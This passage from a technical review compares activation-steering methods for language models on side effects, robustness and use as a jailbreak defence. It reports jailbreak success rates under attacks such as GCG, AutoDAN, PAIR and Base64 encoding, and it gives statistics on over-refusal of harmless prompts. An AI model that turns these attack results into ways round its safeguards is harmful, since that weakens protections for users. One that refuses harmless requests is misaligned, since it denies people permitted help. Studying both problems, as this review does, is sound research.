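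The steering vector v is still a difference of means. Training finds a direction r of length one, and the edit is

new v = v − (r · v) × r, rescaled to the original length of v

If v is (3, 4) and r is (0, 1), the subtraction leaves (3, 0), which the rescaling turns into (5, 0). The training objective for r is

loss = safety loss + λₑ × (effect loss − εₑ) + λ_f × (false refusal loss − ε_f)

The safety loss falls as the steered model gives more probability to words that open a refusal, such as "cannot", after a harmful request. The effect loss measures how much the model's output with the new vector differs from its output with the original vector. The false refusal loss measures any increase in refusal words on harmless prompts. The constants εₑ and ε_f are the limits on the effect loss and the false refusal loss, and ε_f is zero. After every step, the weight λ on each of these two losses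 rises if the loss is over its limit and falls if it is under, so researchers don't have to balance the three aims by hand.

The table gives attack success rates at a steering factor of 1, averaged over three traits and seven test conditions. Six conditions are attacks, and the seventh uses plain harmful requests.

| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
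| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Without the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Without the trained direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Training used three of the six attacks, and the improvement carried over to the other three (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR). The edited vectors' average effect was 105% of the original for Qwen2.5 7B, 113% for Llama and 88% for Qwen2.5 14B. On harmless prompts that sound alarming, the false refusal rate was at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's.

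On Llama with the corrigibility vector, removing the limits on the other two losses raised false refusals by 50 points and made the model refuse most questions about the trait itself.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the unsafe part of a vector is largely separable from the useful part. Their results support this for three traits, which they chose because those traits are easy to steer. But the edit seems to do more than remove the unsafe part. On Qwen2.5 7B, adding the edited vector lowered AutoDAN's success rate by 19 points, and subtracting it lowered the rate by 32. A shift along a single refusal direction would lower the rate in one case and raise it in the other.

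### Changes in other behaviour

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) introduced *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that covers nine areas of behaviour with 18 datasets, and presented it at a conference in 2026. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias, and measured what else changed. They used five methods, all of which compute their directions from means or principal components, without gradient training.

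They call the unintended change entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all datasets outside the target area)

Changes of +0.03 and −0.04 on two datasets give √((0.0009 + 0.0016) ÷ 2) = 0.035. Squaring removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a loss of the same size. The measure shows how much a vector disturbs the model, but a reader has to check the result for each dataset to see whether the vector made the model worse.

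Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% on average. Social behaviour, which includes sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, changed most and worsened by up to 76%. Steering to reduce made-up answers moved Gemma's political opinions left and Llama's right. It also left Llama partly jailbroken and more willing to agree with toxic statements, even when the steering applied only to prompts that met a condition.

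Conditional steering usually caused fewer side effects for the same benefit, but it did not help with bias. The prompts in the bias tests resembled ordinary instructions too closely, so the condition triggered when it should not have. A simpler safeguard was to reject any vector that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a set amount. Without that filter, entanglement often more than doubled.

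Siu and colleagues tested removing refusal but not strengthening it, because adding the refusal vector tends to make a model refuse everything. Their results therefore do not show how a defensive vector affects the rest of a model's behaviour.

### How SteerScope compares methods

None of these studies tested the trained methods that do best on AxBench. SteerScope includes most of them: RePS, LoReFT, ReFT-r1, PSR, HyperSteer and FLAS. It compares 19 activation methods in all, along with LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting. Yang and colleagues ran them on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with 500 AxBench concepts. DeepSeek-V3.2 generated new training data, with 72 pairs of responses per concept.

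Of SteerScope's 15 measures, one is AxBench's concept rating and eleven are side effects:

- relevance to the instruction and fluency, on AxBench's scale
- accuracy on tests of knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and common misconceptions
- success at following checkable formatting instructions
- two measures of social bias
- the attack success rate and false refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful and harmless requests

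The remaining three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much its results vary with the choice of examples.

For each side effect, Yang and colleagues subtract the steered model's result from the unsteered model's and divide by the measure's full range, reversing the sign where lower is better. The composite is the average of the eleven values. For example, if fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its scale of 0 to 2, the loss is 0.2. If knowledge accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, the loss is 0.05. If nothing else changes, the composite is 0.25 ÷ 11, or about 0.023.

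Stronger edits express more of the concept but have more side effects, so comparing methods at a single strength can mislead. SteerScope runs most adjustable methods at 14 strengths and plots the composite against the concept rating. A steering method beats prompting outright if any point on its curve has both a higher concept rating and a lower composite than prompting.

No activation method did so on either model. At its best strength, PSR at every layer raised the concept rating by 1.20 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12. For methods with a strength setting, side effects generally grew with the concept rating. Weak steering occasionally improved other abilities, such as the 2B model's knowledge accuracy, but reversing the direction eliminated those gains or turned them into losses.

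Weighting eleven very different measures equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When all sets were equally likely, no method beat prompting outright in 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few measures, the figures fell to 89% and 92%. An operator who cares about only one or two side effects therefore has a better chance of finding a steering method that beats the prompt.

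### Scores on the larger model

One steering method beats prompting on AxBench's steering score, which counts only the concept, relevance and fluency. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B. The gain is the improvement in steering score over the unsteered model, measured in English on 50 concepts. The next two columns show how much the concept rating rose and how much relevance to the instruction fell.

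| Method | Gain | Concept rating | Loss of relevance | Gain kept in other languages | Gain from 24 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR, every layer | 1.180 | 1.410 | 0.198 | 96% | 0.914 |
| Prompting | 1.028 | 1.084 | 0.038 | 95% | 1.062 |
| One-sentence prompt | 0.985 | 1.453 | 0.514 | 86% | 1.061 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.935 | 1.223 | 0.326 | 93% | 0.469 |
| LoReFT | 0.917 | 1.225 | 0.389 | 80% | 0.587 |
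| HyperSteer | 0.913 | 1.246 | 0.442 | 76% | 0.714 |
| RePS | 0.879 | 1.387 | 0.663 | 76% | 0.583 |
| FLAS | 0.854 | 1.150 | 0.412 | 70% | 0.171 |
| LoRA | 0.690 | 0.819 | 0.187 | 94% | 0.095 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.576 | 1.241 | 0.910 | 61% | 0.233 |
| Difference of means | 0.346 | 0.457 | 0.379 | 88% | 0.209 |

PSR has the better steering score because its answers express more of the concept, as in Heyman and Vandeputte's own tests. The prompt kept answers closer to the question. The composite also counts losses that the steering score leaves out, so the two results for PSR are compatible.

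Yang and colleagues argue that steering still has an advantage because an operator can adjust its strength to push a concept further than the usual prompt does. The one-sentence prompt weakens this argument on the larger model. This prompt, which tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense, raised the concept rating more than any steering method in the table did at its chosen strength. It also reduced relevance less than RePS did and slightly improved fluency. Blunter wording can therefore provide rough control over strength, at least on a model that follows instructions well. On the 2B model, the same prompt raised the concept rating by only 0.765, compared with 1.312 for PSR.

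Methods with a trained edit generally had better trade-offs than those without one, but not always. AxBench's plain vector, trained with the language-modelling loss, gained only 0.057 on the 9B model, far less than difference of means did.

### Other languages and small training sets

Yang and colleagues gave the models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, then divided the average gain in those languages by the gain in English. For prompting on the 9B model, the ratio was 0.978 ÷ 1.028, or 95%.

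The differences were larger on the 2B model. Prompting kept all of its gain and PSR at every layer kept 92%, while HyperSteer and RePS each kept 57% and FLAS 43%. In most cases the concept still appeared, but the answers became less relevant. HyperSteer's concept rating on the 9B model was slightly higher in the other languages than in English, while its loss of relevance nearly doubled, from 0.442 to 0.820. An operator with users in several languages would miss this increase if they tested only in English.

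SteerScope measures sample efficiency as the share of its full-data gain that a method reaches with fewer examples. HyperSteer and difference of means kept a relatively large share with very few examples, while FLAS, LoRA, ReFT-r1 and PSR at every layer needed more. A method with a low share can still score high. In a separate test with 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, PSR at every layer gained 0.914 on the 9B model, more than any other steering method. The last column of the table comes from that test, which used different instructions and a different sampling method, so it is only roughly comparable with the first column. Prompting does not learn from the examples and appears there for reference.

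### Limits of the comparison

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and both versions are small. The 9B model's results are more relevant, but they cannot show how the methods compare on current models.

All single-layer methods used layer 20. In the 9B model, this layer is about halfway through, and RePS had scored higher there than at the other layer Wu and colleagues tested. In the 2B model, it is more than three-quarters of the way through, and RePS had scored much lower there than at layer 10. The 2B results therefore understate the performance of at least one single-layer method, and PSR applied at every layer may have done better partly because it doesn't depend on the choice of a single layer.

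The steering strengths used for the table were chosen on the same instructions as the main evaluation, which could make the steering methods look slightly better than they are. Each method also had to use one strength for all concepts, whereas AxBench chooses one for each concept, and this could make the methods look worse. Neither problem affects prompting. The curves avoid the first problem because they show every strength tested, but an operator who tuned the strength for each concept might get a better curve.

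SteerScope trained HyperSteer and FLAS on only 500 concepts, compared with about 16,000 in their own papers. Jin and colleagues had found that FLAS needed thousands of concepts to outscore prompting. SteerScope also tested both networks on concepts from their training data, so its scores do not show how well they handle new instructions.

SteerScope's JailbreakBench test measures whether steering a model towards a topic such as casinos makes it more willing to answer harmful requests. This is a useful check for side effects, and it covers both trained and computed methods. Its most important limit for the question of defence is that none of the vectors was meant to make the model safer, so the result is not evidence about steering as a defence.

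### One fixed strength under stress

Operators are unlikely to retune a vector for every kind of prompt. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore used separate data to choose one strength for each method and kept it for all later tests. They compared two vectors based on principal components, the multiple-choice version of difference of means, and inference-time intervention (ITI), which SteerScope's catalogue lists among the trained methods.

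A method must reliably produce the behaviour on ordinary questions, preserve general abilities, and keep its effect when the prompt changes. The third requirement is judged by the worst result under any change. In the published summary for refusal, which covers difference of means and ITI on four models, neither method met all three requirements on any model. Difference of means preserved general abilities on all four models, while ITI did so on none. Only difference of means on Gemma 7B kept enough of its effect when the prompt changed.

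Encoding the questions in Base64 weakened the steering most. On Llama 2 7B, the average probability of the refusing answer under difference of means fell from 0.77 to 0.51. The results for other models and for ITI were also close to 0.5, which is what guessing between two answers would give. The models may have been unable to read the questions, in which case the result is not specific to steering. Role-play prompts had mixed effects and sometimes strengthened the steering. All the tests were multiple-choice, so they show little about how these vectors affect written answers.

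### Damage near a repaired failure

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested steering as a defence. They began with 15,314 harmful prompts and eight models, and kept 400 cases, 50 per model, in which the model had given a usable harmful answer. They then steered four of the models to refuse and checked how those models responded to similar prompts.

Each failure gets 29 neighbours. Nineteen are harmful rewordings, including translations and misspellings. The other ten are harmless prompts, of which five have the same structure as the original and five reuse its alarming words. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless neighbours answered.

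| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| Conditional activation steering | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
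| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

The selective methods were better than the constant vector, but none did well on all four models. AlphaSteer came closest on Qwen, but on Gemma it missed a third of the harmful prompts and lowered MMLU accuracy by 10 points. The comparison has no written instruction or separate classifier as a baseline. Its rewordings are fixed, so it does not show how well the defences would work against an adaptive attacker.

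General benchmarks can also fail to show the damage. On Llama, conditional activation steering lowered MMLU accuracy by less than 0.1 points but reduced the share of harmless neighbours the model answered by 26 points.

With AlphaSteer, Llama answered 73.8% of the harmless neighbours, compared with 91.2% of the alarming-sounding questions in Sheng and colleagues' tests. Canesse and colleagues found that most of this loss came from prompts with the same structure as the harmful ones, and little from prompts with the same alarming words. A test of only alarming-sounding questions would largely miss that kind of over-refusal.
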